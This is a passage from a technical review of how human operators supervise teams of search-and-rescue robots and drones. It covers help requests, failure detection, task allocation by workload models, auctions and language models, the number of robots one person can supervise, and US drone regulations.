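With the learned policy, the robot explored significantly more than in either of the other conditions, and participants reported a significantly lower workload. It also made fewer requests for help than under the fixed rules, and more of them succeeded. Recovery time and trust did not differ significantly. Jiang and colleagues suggest that trust was slightly higher with the fixed rules because people could connect those alerts to visible signs such as the robot stopping.

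This is good evidence that better-timed requests help novices explore with one robot. The study covered only one task and one test area, and its records were not detailed enough to compare kinds of failure. It is also unclear how much experienced operators would benefit. Even the learned policy sent a request every 56 seconds on average, so four robots asking at that rate would interrupt their operator on average every 14 seconds.

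### Failures the robot does not notice

Participants in the Spot study said the alerts meant they didn't have to watch the robot continuously. This frees the operator for other work, but an operator who waits for alerts will miss any failure that the robot doesn't detect. If no alert arrives, the robot may be fine, it may have failed without detecting the failure, or it may have lost radio contact.

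Failure detectors still miss some failures. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), a detector that required two warning signs at once predicted 91% of failures. The paper suggests raising an alarm on either sign alone where failures could endanger people, which catches more failures but causes more false alarms. The detector in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) caught 99% of failures on one task, with 3% false alarms. For two tasks on a physical robot, however, it had at most 11 failures to learn from in one and 14 in the other. Examples of robots failing in collapsed buildings are likely to be even rarer.

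An alarm can also come too late. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted simulated arm tasks from many points before each failure. In one set of 66 failures, only 14 included a point from which the robot had at least an even chance of success by carrying on. The number rose to 34 when the robot could either carry on or run a short scripted recovery. Giving the operator another way to help, such as a second robot that can push the first one free, may therefore be as useful as a better detector.

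A more basic problem is that the software checks only for the kinds of failure its designers chose. Jiang and colleagues' policy measures success by newly explored area. If the third robot explores under the sagging ceiling, it earns a reward at every step, so the policy has little incentive to ask for help. A robot whose camera is covered in dust can also keep mapping rooms with its laser scanner while missing the people in them. Conlon and colleagues' method would miss both problems if the robot stayed on schedule, because in their tests it checked only position.

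*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) presents another failure detector and recommends using such software alongside other safeguards. In the office building, the third robot should need approval to enter the unstable room even when its confidence is high. The operator should also check each robot's video at set intervals. Each robot should send a regular status message so the operator's screen can raise an alarm when the messages stop.

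## Dividing tasks by workload, capability and switching cost

A request for help gives the operator one problem to solve, which usually takes a minute or two. Sometimes it is better to reassign a whole task. Dynamic task allocation means deciding during the mission which tasks the human does and which the robot does.

### The allocation problem

The problem has four parts:

- A set of tasks, such as steering the first robot and sorting thermal images.
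- A set of agents, meaning the people, robots and programs that could do them.
- A predicted performance for each agent on each task.
- A cost for each change to the current assignment.

The best allocation is the one with the highest value of

*expected duration × total predicted performance − total cost of changes*

Each task goes to one agent or stays unassigned. How long an assignment lasts matters because the switching cost arises once, while the gain from better performance accumulates until the next change.

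Suppose the first robot has crossed the rubble in the lobby and reached a clear corridor. The table gives invented predictions in points per minute. The operator and the software can each do only one task at a time.

| Task | Operator | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Steering the first robot | 8 | 6 |
| Sorting thermal images | 9 | 4 |

The operator steers and the software sorts the images, which scores 8 + 4 = 12 points a minute. Swapping the tasks would score 6 + 9 = 15. But the operator needs 40 seconds to get oriented in the images, which loses 6 points, and the robot stands still for 20 seconds while its planner starts, which loses 2. If the robot takes two minutes to get through the corridor, the current arrangement scores 24 points and the swap scores 30 − 8 = 22. The swap scores more only if it lasts longer than 2 minutes 40 seconds.

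Predictions also fluctuate. Suppose the swap looks better whenever the score for automatic steering is above 3, and dust makes that score waver between 2 and 4. An allocator that ignores switching costs will keep swapping the tasks back and forth. A minimum-gain rule prevents this. If the switching cost is 8 points in either direction and the planner expects an arrangement to last four minutes, the rule should require a gain of more than 8 ÷ 4 = 2 points a minute. The software then takes over the steering only when its score exceeds 5, and gives it back only when the score falls below 1.

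The rule can also keep a poor arrangement in place. If the score settles at 4.9, the team gives up 1.9 points a minute, and after a little over four minutes it has lost more points than it would have lost by swapping.

Two recent systems penalise switching. *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation* (Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty that stops robots from swapping tasks for small gains. *Communication-Aware Heterogeneous Graph Learning for Decentralized Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) penalises its system during training for most switches by operators from one robot to another.

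### A model based on the operator's workload

The simple formula assumes that an agent does a task equally well whatever else it is doing, which is a poor assumption for people. Giele, Mioch and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamic Task Allocation for Human-robot Teams*, therefore predicted performance for whole sets of tasks. This multiplies the options, since one person can be assigned any of 16 combinations of four tasks, or any of 1,024 combinations of ten.

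They applied the idea to urban search and rescue with one operator and one robot. Their model estimates the operator's cognitive task load from the share of time the tasks occupy, the number of switches between tasks, and how demanding the information processing is. Certain combinations of these values indicate that the operator may be overloaded, underloaded, losing vigilance during monotonous work, or in cognitive lock-up, which means being fixed on one task and neglecting the rest.

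Each possible allocation gets a workload score, which falls the longer the problem has lasted:

| Operator's predicted state | Score at the start | Lowest score | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No problem | 1 | 1 | Not applicable |
| Cognitive lock-up | 0.7 | 0.2 | 5 minutes |
| Overload | 0.5 | 0 | 5 minutes |
| Loss of vigilance or underload | 0.5 | 0 | 15 minutes |

A second score accounts for the effort of coordination. For each of the operator's tasks, it is 1 if nothing changes, 0.5 if the robot's autonomy rises, 0.2 if it falls and 0 if the task is entirely new to the operator. A fall scores lower than a rise because it gives the operator more responsibility. If the task changed hands or autonomy level within the past five minutes, another change of level lowers the score by up to a further 0.25. The model averages these scores over the operator's tasks, and the value of the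 allocation is the mean of the workload and coordination scores.

The model chooses a level of autonomy for each task by treating every level as a separate version of the task. Driving by waypoints, for instance, becomes two jobs, with the operator placing the points and the robot driving to them. The model assigns one version of each task to the real agents and the rest to a dummy agent, which means nobody does them. It then searches for the combination with the highest value.

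Suppose the operator has a part in four tasks and has been overloaded for 150 seconds. If nothing changes, the workload score is 0.25 and the coordination score is 1, so the value is 0.63. If more automatic navigation would end the overload, the workload score rises to 1, the coordination score falls to (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.875, and the value rises to 0.94. The model therefore raises the robot's level for navigation and leaves the other three tasks unchanged.

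With these numbers, the coordination cost could not have blocked that change. Even if the score for navigation fell to 0, the new allocation would be worth 0.875, while keeping the old one is worth at most 0.85 once any problem has begun. The cost affects which remedy the model selects, but it doesn't stop the model from making a single change that is predicted to work.

In the first experiment, 13 people explored a virtual office building after an earthquake and marked victims and obstacles on a map. Twelve completed three 15-minute sessions, and one completed a single session. When the estimated load entered a problem region, the model could change the level of autonomy separately for navigation, obstacle recognition and avoidance, victim recognition, and information processing.

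Predicted changes in the operator's load correlated only loosely with actual changes. The correlation was 0.43 for time occupied, 0.32 for information processing and 0.29 for task switches, the last of which was not significant. Even the strongest correlation accounts for less than a fifth of the variation. Participants were fairly neutral about the timing of the changes (2.65 on a five-point scale) and thought the changes themselves inappropriate (2.10). They found it hard to trust the model and to accept having no control over the allocation. The experiment had no comparison with a fixed allocation, so it doesn't show whether the model helped people search.

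Giele and colleagues suggested letting operators agree in advance which tasks may move and when. In their proposal, the model would decide when workload is high and only make proposals when it is low, taking each agent's abilities and preferences into account. Later researchers have worked on these ideas, mostly one at a time. Some of the work for rescue operators is still at an early stage. *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming* (Maben, Jena and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator that records what an operator perceives, decides and does, so that software might later infer the operator's intentions and adapt its help. The paper demonstrates the simulator on one example mission, without a trial.

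### Measuring the operator's workload

The 2015 model calculates workload from the tasks. Software can also estimate it from the operator's heart rate, gaze or brain activity, but none of these signals measures workload directly. Heart rate also rises with fear, heat and physical effort. A gaze tracker fails when the operator turns away, and muscle movements disturb brain recordings. An operator in a vehicle beside a damaged building could easily encounter all of these problems within a minute.

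Performance alone is not a good substitute for measuring workload, because people do badly with too little work as well as with too much. *Cognitive Load-based Affective Workload Allocation for Multi-human Multi-robot Teams* (Jo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) represents this with a bell-shaped curve. If performance peaks at a workload of 50 on some scale, operators at 30 and 70 perform equally well, but the one at 30 needs more work and the one at 70 needs less.

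Their controller shares work among several operators. It gives equal weight to a workload estimate from physiological and behavioural data and to the operators' own questionnaire answers. Each measure partly protects against errors in the other, since sensors can malfunction and people can exaggerate their workload to get less to do. But if the performance curve has a standard deviation of 20 and a faulty sensor reports 90 for an operator whose workload is really 50, the combined estimate of their performance drops to 57% of the peak. The controller might then take work away from the person best able to do it.

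Jo and colleagues trained the controller on simulated operators, assuming that the sensor estimates were correct and the answers honest. They then tried several allocation strategies with 32 people who monitored security-camera video in teams. They concluded that it helps to use both sensor estimates and operators' answers, and to ask for consent before moving work. This fits the complaints about lack of control in the 2015 experiment. However, monitoring security cameras is calmer than a rescue, and answering a questionnaire takes attention that operators may need for the search. For now, it seems better to use workload sensing to suggest changes than to impose them.

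### Several people and several robots

With more than one operator, the allocator has to choose which operator helps which robot, as well as who does each task. This choice depends partly on the operators' skills. In the simulation by Yuan and colleagues, a drone specialist cuts the time a drone needs for its work at a site by 35%, but makes a ground robot 20% slower. The robots can work without operators, so human help serves to improve their performance. That help is scarce because operators tire and each can control only one robot at a time.

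A poor radio link makes this harder because a robot may plan around an operator who is no longer free. In one simulated case, a robot chose a difficult task because its last report listed an operator as available. When help didn't come, it sent a query, learned that the operator was busy with another robot, and switched to a task it could do alone.

Radio capacity is limited, so a robot's query takes the place of a status report, and the operator's reply competes with control commands. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the robots to decide when to ask and whom. They gave no direct reward for asking, so the robots learned to send queries only to the extent that the answers improved the mission.

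The main measure was the value of completed tasks, with a discount for late ones. In the largest scenario, with 16 robots, six operators and 112 tasks, the method beat its closest competitor by about 10 percentage points. In the smallest, with four robots and two operators, an older method with centralised allocation did better. The advantage of queries also grew as the links got worse. These results are a good reason to include communication in the allocation problem, but the operators were simulated. Real people may tire differently, refuse a request or take longer to understand a robot's situation.

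### Robots that bid for tasks

In the Subterranean Challenge, the robots of the Australian team, CSIRO Data61, divided their work through an auction (O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, *Dynamic Task Allocation Approaches for Coordinated Exploration of Subterranean Environments*).

Each robot keeps an ordered list of tasks. Every task has a reward that shrinks with the time the robot needs to complete it, including the time for earlier tasks on the list:

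*value of a list = sum of (reward × discount^completion time)*

The robot tries a new task at each position on its list. Its bid is the increase in value at the best position.

Suppose the discount is 0.9 per minute and every task has a reward of 10. The second robot is on its way to an archive two minutes away, so its list is worth 10 × 0.9² = 8.1. It then learns of an unexplored storeroom one minute away. Visiting the storeroom first would finish the two tasks after one and three minutes, for 9 + 7.29 = 16.29. Visiting the archive first would finish them after two and four minutes, for 14.66. The robot therefore plans to visit the storeroom first and bids the increase in its list's value, 16.29 − 8.1 = 8.19. The third robot is idle but three minutes away, so it bids 7.29 and loses.

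The robots broadcast their bids and all use the same rules to determine the winner, so they don't need a central auctioneer. Any group of robots that can communicate with each other can divide its tasks without the operator. When a robot receives information that conflicts with its own, it applies four rules in order:

1. A finished task stays finished.
2. The operator's most recent manual assignment wins.
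3. If two robots hold the same task, the higher bid wins.
4. Otherwise, the most recent update wins.

Two robots that are out of contact may still search the same room, because the rules can resolve the conflict only after the information gets through.

The robots also choose tasks one at a time, always taking the one that adds the most reward, rather than searching for a perfect allocation. In the algorithm the team adapted, this guarantees at least half the best possible reward when all tasks are known in advance. Underground, new tasks appear constantly, so a more exact plan would soon be out of date. O'Brien and colleagues describe the same dilemma as in the corridor example. Robots leave tasks unfinished if they replan too often, but ignore important changes if they never do.

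### How the operator enters the auction

Chen, O'Brien and colleagues (2022) explain in *Multi-modal User Interface for Multi-robot Control in Underground Environments* how the operator can influence the bidding. For example, the operator can create a task on the map, such as going to the canteen, and let the robots' bids determine which one does it. Such a task gets a higher priority by default, which the system treats as an infinitely higher reward, so a robot would go to the canteen before the storeroom even if its bid for the canteen were only 3. Changing a priority is also easier than guessing what reward would have the desired effect.

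The operator can also assign a task to a particular robot, even if another robot is already carrying it out. Under the second rule, this assignment takes priority over any bid.

As a third option, the operator can mark a priority region, which changes the priority of many tasks at once, and can limit it to certain robots or kinds of task. One type of region covers a fixed volume, such as a room on the map. The other also covers everything beyond a chosen point on the robots' routes from the start. Robinson and colleagues found the second type particularly effective where nobody knows how far a space extends. After the caretaker's remark about the canteen, the operator could mark the second-floor landing before any robot had mapped the rooms behind it.

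Priority regions are powerful but can be hard to use, according to *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021), an earlier account of the same system. In the paper's example of the auction adapting to the operator's orders, the operator called one robot home and another immediately took over the tasks the first had released.

Both accounts suggest using low priority to keep robots away from dangerous areas. But if low priority only puts a task at the end of the queue, a robot with no other work left may still enter them. The room with the sagging ceiling therefore needs a strict ban on entry. A robot beyond radio range will also keep using the old priorities until it receives the new ones.

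### Matching tasks to different robots

Bids can reflect what each robot is able to do. *Capability-aware Task Allocation and Team Formation Analysis for Cooperative Exploration* (2024) compares teams of wheeled and legged robots on a model of difficult terrain:

| Team | Reward | Robot failures |
|---|---|---|
| One wheeled | 2.07 | 0.86 |
| One legged | 2.57 | 0.59 |
| Two wheeled | 2.56 | 1.53 |
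| One of each | 3.58 | 0.59 |
| Two legged | 3.61 | 0.60 |

The mixed team earned almost as much as a pair of legged robots and had fewer failures than a single wheeled robot working alone. The allocation seems to have kept the wheeled robot away from terrain where it would have failed.

*MOSAIC* uses a related method for robots that explore and take scientific measurements. Each robot scores a task by how well it can do that kind of work, how far it would have to travel and how much battery charge it would use. To save computing time, the robot first estimates the score from the straight-line distance, then calculates the actual path only for promising tasks. It does not take a task if another robot has registered a higher score. Unlike the CSIRO auction, the method relies on a central list of tasks at mission control.

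The designers also recommend having at least two robots for every role, so that the loss of one doesn't make some tasks impossible. In a field test with five robots, one failed completely, but the team still finished 82.3% of its tasks.

### Language models as allocators

An operator may find it easier to say "finish the second floor first" than to draw a region on a map. A language model can translate such a request into a plan, but may be a poor choice for controlling the whole team. *Variable autonomy for human-robot teaming* summarises an early test by Lakhnati and colleagues (2024), in which a language model alone controlled simulated robots and their changes of autonomy. The same input could produce different results, and the connection to a remote server caused delays. Many users treated the robots as unequal conversation partners and gave only basic commands, while people without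 such expectations had more complex conversations.

Later designs give the language model a smaller role. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2026), a person can start on any part of a shared task, and the robot chooses from what remains. A language model converts the person's spoken preferences into scores: 0.01 if they want the robot to do a job, 100 if they want to do it themselves, and 1 if they express no preference. The software multiplies each score by other factors, such as one for whether the person is already using the same object. A factor of zero rules the job out, and the robot takes the available job with the lowest nonzero score.

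If the model returns any other number, the software resets all the preferences to 1. This catches invalid output but not misunderstandings. If the model returns 0.01 when the person meant 100, the value passes the check, and the robot first takes the job the person wanted to keep. Even a value of 100 only delays the robot, which will take the job once no job with a lower value is available. In a test with 14 people, the system showed promise for intuitive collaboration without raising their perceived workload. Merlo and colleagues designed it for light work such as assembly, where a misunderstanding does much less harm than in a rescue.

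Mendoza and colleagues tested a language model in a simulated city with a spreading fire, where robots had to find 14 groups of people and escort them to safety. The model decides what needs doing and how many drones a separate program can use to search the area continuously. A conventional optimisation program decides which ground robot does each job, minimising the total time to reach and complete the jobs. Before assigning anything, the software checks that every action and place in the model's plan exists, and returns faulty plans for correction.

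The table compares this system with altered versions of it and with two earlier designs. A token is a short piece of text that the model reads or writes.

| Version | People rescued | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 98% | 0.41 |
| Without the separate search program | 93% | 0.89 |
| With the whole mission history in every prompt | 83% | 1.16 |
| SPINE-HT, an earlier planner | 89% | 2.40 |
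| CoMuRoS, another earlier planner | 32.5% | 0.45 |

More information made the model's decisions worse, probably because it gave old reports too much weight over the current situation. The full system instead gives the model a fresh summary each time. With two other language models, the full system still rescued 92% and 97% of people.

*LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2025) reports high success rates for CoMuRoS in its designers' own tests, both in simulation and on real robots, and compares eight language models on 22 scenarios. CoMuRoS reassigns tasks in response to events, such as a robot breaking down. In the burning city, however, the model's output repeatedly ruled out exploration as unnecessary because the robots had already seen every region once. The drones were used as escorts, and with nobody searching, few events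 occurred that would have triggered a new plan. Mendoza and colleagues avoid this by giving the model the age of each observation. They rebuilt the main mechanisms of both earlier planners but left out some features of CoMuRoS, so the result is better evidence about those mechanisms than about the original system.

The evidence for the full system comes from five simulated runs per version. Each simulation step represents 100 seconds, so the test provides little evidence about the network delays that Lakhnati and colleagues encountered. The operator also can't yet change the mission while it is running. *MOSAIC* rejected language models for its robots because the models usually need a continuous connection to outside servers, which a disaster may cut. A smaller model on the operator's laptop would avoid this, and the robots could keep bidding for tasks if they lost contact with it. In the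 office building, the model might turn the caretaker's remark into a priority region for the canteen and show it on the map, so that the operator can correct a misunderstanding before the robots act on it.

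## How many robots one person can supervise

The invented mission has four robots. An auction could divide tasks among forty, but one person may not be able to supervise that many. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise effectively at once, and researchers usually estimate it from two durations.

Neglect time is how long a robot performs acceptably unattended. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used it to measure a robot's autonomy. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to restore acceptable performance. Both times depend on what counts as acceptable. If it is acceptable for a robot to stand at a closed door for a minute, its neglect time is a minute longer.

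Suppose each robot has a neglect time of 180 seconds and an interaction time of 30. The operator spends 30 seconds on the first robot and leaves it. Before it needs attention again, there is time to help 180 ÷ 30 = 6 others. Counting the first robot, the operator can supervise seven:

*fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1*

Either doubling the neglect time to 360 seconds or halving the interaction time to 15 seconds would raise the fan-out to 13. A better screen can therefore raise fan-out as much as a better robot can. Interaction time is hard to measure directly because operators spend much of it reading the screen and thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead measured fan-out and the time robots stayed active, then calculated the interaction effort from those.

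### Waiting for attention

The formula assumes that the operator turns to each robot the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, argued that estimates should include waiting time:

*fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1*

If each robot in the example waits 60 seconds for attention, the fan-out drops from seven to 180 ÷ 90 + 1 = 3.

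Whether three robots is a real limit depends on why each robot waits. If the operator spends those 60 seconds working out where the robot is, each robot takes up 90 seconds of the operator's time, so three robots fill the whole 270-second cycle and are the limit. If the robot waits because the operator is busy with other robots, the operator's time isn't lost. With perfectly even timing, a 60-second queue would arise with nine robots, since nine 30-second interactions also fill the cycle. But nine robots would get no more done than seven, because an average of six are working at any moment in both cases. So when the wait comes from queuing, the figure of three is a penalty for delay and not a literal maximum.

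In a simulation of identical, independent drones, Cummings and Mitchell found that including waiting times cut the predicted number of drones one operator could supervise by up to 67%. Most of the waiting came from operators losing situation awareness. A 67% cut would reduce an operator's capacity from seven drones to two.

### Approvals and vetoes

Requiring approval adds interactions even when the robot isn't in trouble. Suppose each robot also stops for approval after every 45 seconds of driving, and each answer takes 15 seconds. For every 180 seconds a robot drives, the operator spends 60 seconds on four approvals and 30 seconds on the usual help, so the fan-out is again 180 ÷ 90 + 1 = 3. If each decision took 90 seconds, as object reviews did with CoSTAR's early interface, the operator could supervise only one robot.

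On-the-loop control appears to remove this limit, because no robot has to stop for an answer. If the operator never needs to intervene, the interaction time is zero and the formula gives no maximum.

However, an operator with a veto still has to examine the robots' planned actions. Suppose three level 6 robots each give 30 seconds' warning before entering a room, at the same moment, and each decision takes 15 seconds. The operator can judge only two of the entries before the third robot goes in unchecked. The formula doesn't capture this failure because no robot has waited. Too many robots lead to unchecked actions when the operator can only veto, rather than the delays that occur when the operator has to approve each action. A test of on-the-loop control should therefore record how many warnings the operator judged in time, as well as how long robots stood idle.

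Cummings and Mitchell also examined management by exception, a highly automated arrangement in which the operator intervenes only when necessary. This arrangement should largely eliminate queues, but predicted capacity still fell by 36% because of lost situation awareness.

### Where the formula fails

Even if the averages are right, robots rarely need help at evenly spaced times. The table shows results for the same example under a standard queueing model designed for one repairer looking after several machines. Neglect and interaction times still average 180 and 30 seconds, but individual times vary randomly, following exponential distributions.

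| Robots | Operator busy | Average wait for attention | Average number of robots working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41% | 10 seconds | 2.5 |
| 4 | 53% | 16 seconds | 3.2 |
| 7 | 81% | 48 seconds | 4.9 |
| 10 | 96% | 104 seconds | 5.7 |

With seven robots, the operator is idle almost a fifth of the time, yet a robot that needs help waits 48 seconds on average. Adding three robots raises the average number working at once by less than one.

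This model is still optimistic because it assumes the robots fail independently. If dust stopped all four robots in the office building at once and the operator took 30 seconds to help each one, the last would wait 90 seconds.

The robots' tasks also differ, so a single neglect time doesn't apply to all of them. It is easier to add up the share of the operator's time that each robot takes. A robot's share is its interaction time divided by the sum of its interaction and neglect times. In the original example this is 30 ÷ 210, or 14%, so seven robots take 100%. In a mixed team, the first robot might be crossing rubble and need 20 seconds of help after every 20 seconds alone, which takes 50% of the operator's time. The drone might need 20 seconds after every 60, or 25%, and two robots in clear corridors 14% each. The total is about 104%, so these four robots are slightly too many for one operator.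 When the first robot reaches a corridor, the total falls to 68%.

Operators also have to rebuild their situation awareness each time they change robots. If this takes 20 seconds, the interaction time in the original example rises from 30 seconds to 50, and the fan-out falls from seven to four. A map that shows where each robot is and what it last did can shorten this step. Operators still have to get oriented after each help request, even when the requests are better timed.

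### Early experiments with simulated rescue robots

By 2007, researchers had tested people with up to eight simulated robots, but mostly on navigation. Wang and Lewis, in *Mixed-initiative multirobot control in USAR*, studied search instead. Fourteen people with no experience controlling robots used three simulated robots to look for 14 victims in each of two damaged buildings. In one 20-minute session, the robots moved only when the participant gave them a route or steered them. In the other, the robots explored on their own and avoided searching the same areas, but the participant could step in at any time.

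Participants covered more ground when the robots explored by themselves. The evidence that they also found more victims is weaker. *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue*, an earlier report on the same experiment by Wang, Lewis and Scerri, found a significant difference with a one-tailed test (p = 0.044). The later paper used a two-tailed test, which gave p = 0.088.

Wang and Lewis also ran the robots without an operator, counting a victim as found if they filled at least a ninth of a robot's small camera picture for two seconds. The robots explored about as much as they did under supervision, but found a median of only five victims, compared with seven and eight for the participants in the two buildings. This suggests that people contributed mainly by recognising victims, although the result depends on a fairly arbitrary detection rule.

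Participants who switched between robots more often found more victims. The number of switches accounted for 54% of the variation between people when the robots explored by themselves, and 37% when they didn't. This is surprising if every switch disrupts the operator's work. Wang and Lewis think the map helped people stay oriented, while frequent switching let them check more places before the robots moved on. But skilled operators may both switch faster and find more victims, so the result doesn't show that telling people to switch more often would help.

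Later work by the same group used larger teams. Wang, Lewis and Chien, in *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, report that people in an earlier experiment were at or over their limit when they had to search for victims and plan routes for 12 robots. People who only had to look for victims in the robots' video found twice as many and reported a much lower workload. Both groups had 12 robots, so a fan-out figure means little without a description of the operator's job.

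### Sharing robots between operators

Two operators can each take half of the robots, or both can help any robot that needs attention. In the queueing model above, a robot waits 48 seconds on average if two operators have seven robots each. If they share all 14, the average falls to 33 seconds, because neither operator is idle while robots queue for the other. But an operator who shares robots knows less about each one. If getting oriented took an extra 15 seconds, that would more than cancel the time saved.

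Wang, Lewis and Chien tested shared control in 2010 with 30 pairs of people. Each pair had 25 minutes to search a simulated office building with 24 robots. For half of the pairs, the robots planned their own routes and the operators took over only when a robot got stuck.

| Average per pair | Robots planned routes | Operators planned routes |
|---|---|---|
| Victims found | 15.9 | 12.3 |
| Area explored (m²) | 730 | 639 |
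| Times a victim left a camera's view unmarked | 70 | 43 |
| Seconds from selecting a robot to marking a victim | 31 | 19 |

All four differences were significant. Pairs with automatic route planning found more victims because their robots covered more ground. They found no more victims per square metre, and they missed more of those who appeared on screen. Operators who planned the routes left several robots idle for much of the session, but seemed to have a better idea of what the other robots' cameras showed. The missed victims would matter more in a real search than the average score reflects, because rescuers may not return to a room that a robot has already covered.

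The pairs chose how to share the work. Eleven controlled all the robots jointly, 12 split them into two groups and seven had no consistent strategy. Pairs that controlled the robots jointly found more victims, but this comparison is misleading on its own because eight of those 11 pairs had automatic route planning, compared with three of the 12 that split the robots. In an analysis that accounted for automation, the pairs' strategy was still associated with the number of victims found per square metre, but the result was only narrowly significant (p = 0.042).

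Sharing also caused confusion. Operators later deleted nearly half of the victim markings they made with shared robots, compared with about 16% when each operator had their own robots. The robots rarely needed rescuing, so operators had little chance to benefit from helping each other with a queue of robots that needed help.

### When the number of robots changes

All of these experiments kept the number of robots fixed. In a real mission, robots break down, run out of battery or return to radio range, so the number an operator supervises can change several times an hour. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how such changes affect the operator.

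Thirty-four people recruited online watched seven-second clips of simulated drones flying across a map. Each drone was one of four colours, and one drone disappeared between two and four seconds into each clip. Participants then named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. In the first study, 16 people saw between 4 and 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. In the second, 18 people saw between 8 and 24 drones, and the number changed by up to 16 between clips.

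Hunt and colleagues compared each clip with clips that had the same number of drones but followed no change in that number. After an increase of two drones, participants generally rated their workload the same or lower. After a decrease of two, they rated it the same or higher, as if some of the earlier effort remained. Changes of four showed a similar but weaker pattern. Accuracy did not clearly depend on the direction of these small changes.

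With changes of eight, the differences in workload disappeared, but accuracy was lower after every increase and higher after every decrease. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change resets the operator's mental state. They count this as support for their third hypothesis, which predicted that larger changes would move workload further from the baseline, but the measured differences got smaller. The groups were also small, and the paper reports averages with standard errors instead of significance tests.

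The advice to add robots gradually seems sensible, especially since accuracy dropped after large increases. Hunt and colleagues also suggest using a large change to clear leftover workload, but this needs much more evidence before anyone tries it in a rescue. They point out that software can do most of this kind of monitoring, and that real operators spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. If two robots return to radio range together, for example, the interface could present one robot's findings before the other's, unless either has an urgent report.

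### Fewer pilots than drones

Some police and fire services send drones to emergency calls ahead of their crews. A service may own more drones than it has pilots, because one pilot can fly several in turn. Supervising several in the air at once is a much larger step. Lawrence (2026), in *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take*, relays a claim by Adam Bry, chief executive of the drone maker Skydio, that better reliability and autonomous flight could let police expand their programmes without adding an operator for every drone. Bry's company sells the drones, and his forecast is not evidence of how many one pilot can safely supervise.

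Under section 107.35 of the US small-drone rules, in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations, nobody may currently act as pilot or visual observer for more than one drone at a time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) justified the limit in 2016 by calling the work "a concentration-intensive activity", in a passage reprinted by Rupprecht Law. The limit is the same whether the pilot steers by hand or watches an autopilot. It applies only to aircraft, so the operator at the office building could fly the one drone outside the windows while supervising three ground robots, but would need a second pilot or a waiver to add another drone.

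According to the FAA's *Part 107 Waivers* page, one pilot needs a waiver to fly several drones at once. One FAA *Certificate of Waiver*, with a 2021 number, lets a person act as pilot or observer for more than one small drone, but only in the operations it describes. Most commercial drones also need a waiver to fly beyond the pilot's visual line of sight. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* notes that this seriously limits their use in disasters, where the area to inspect may stretch for dozens of miles.

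In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine flights beyond visual line of sight. According to Nilsson's legal summary in *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (2025), the rules would replace the fixed limit of one drone with a general standard. A "flight coordinator" could manage several drones, but only as many as they could handle safely in normal and emergency conditions. Responsibility for safety would move from the individual pilot to the organisation. The FAA fact sheet also describes permits that limit fleet size, but these don't determine how many drones one person may supervise.

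The coordinator would give high-level commands through an automated system instead of flying by hand. Operators and industry groups objected that this would effectively rule out traditional piloting (DLA Piper, 2025). The trade site DroneXL (2025) proposed an additional "human in the loop" category, with a certified pilot who flies manually or uses simple pre-programmed routes. Under the causal definitions, a pilot who can interrupt a pre-programmed route is on the loop while the drone flies it.

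These rules were still not final in early December 2026. DroneXL (2026) reports that the FAA missed a 1 February deadline set by an executive order. The agency then missed Congress's deadline of 7 December. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that on 8 December the final version was still under White House review, which had begun on 10 July. One disputed provision would sometimes give drones priority over crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position. The one-drone limit therefore still applies to pilots who fly under the existing rules without a waiver.

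If the final rule keeps the emergency standard, average demand will be a poor guide to how many drones a coordinator may supervise, because several could lose satellite navigation at once.

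## What monitoring and approving do to human performance

An operator can supervise robots badly even when there are few enough to manage. People who hand control to a machine tend to notice its failures late, misread them and recover from them slowly. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem, but they use "out of the loop" differently from the causal definitions. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) applies the term to anyone removed from direct, real-time control, including a person who only accepts or rejects a computer's actions. An operator who approves every room entry is in the loop under the causal definitions, but may still lose track of what the robot is doing.

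### Hard cases without practice

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial plant can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machinery and take over when something goes wrong. The operator then handles only the rare, hard cases, without the practice that the easy ones provided.

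Manual skill fades without use. A practised plant operator changes a setting with a few well-timed actions, whereas an unpractised one overshoots and has to correct. This also makes faults harder to diagnose, because the operator can't easily tell whether the process is failing or reacting to their own clumsy input. Knowledge that people seldom use becomes harder to recall. A supervisor also lacks a detailed picture of what the process is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture.

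Suppose the third robot has driven itself for 40 minutes when it wedges a track under a fallen beam. The operator takes the joystick for the first time that day, at the worst spot on the route, without knowing how the robot handles on plaster dust. Bainbridge argues that such a moment calls for an operator who is more skilled and less busy than average, but automation tends to leave operators less skilled and busier.

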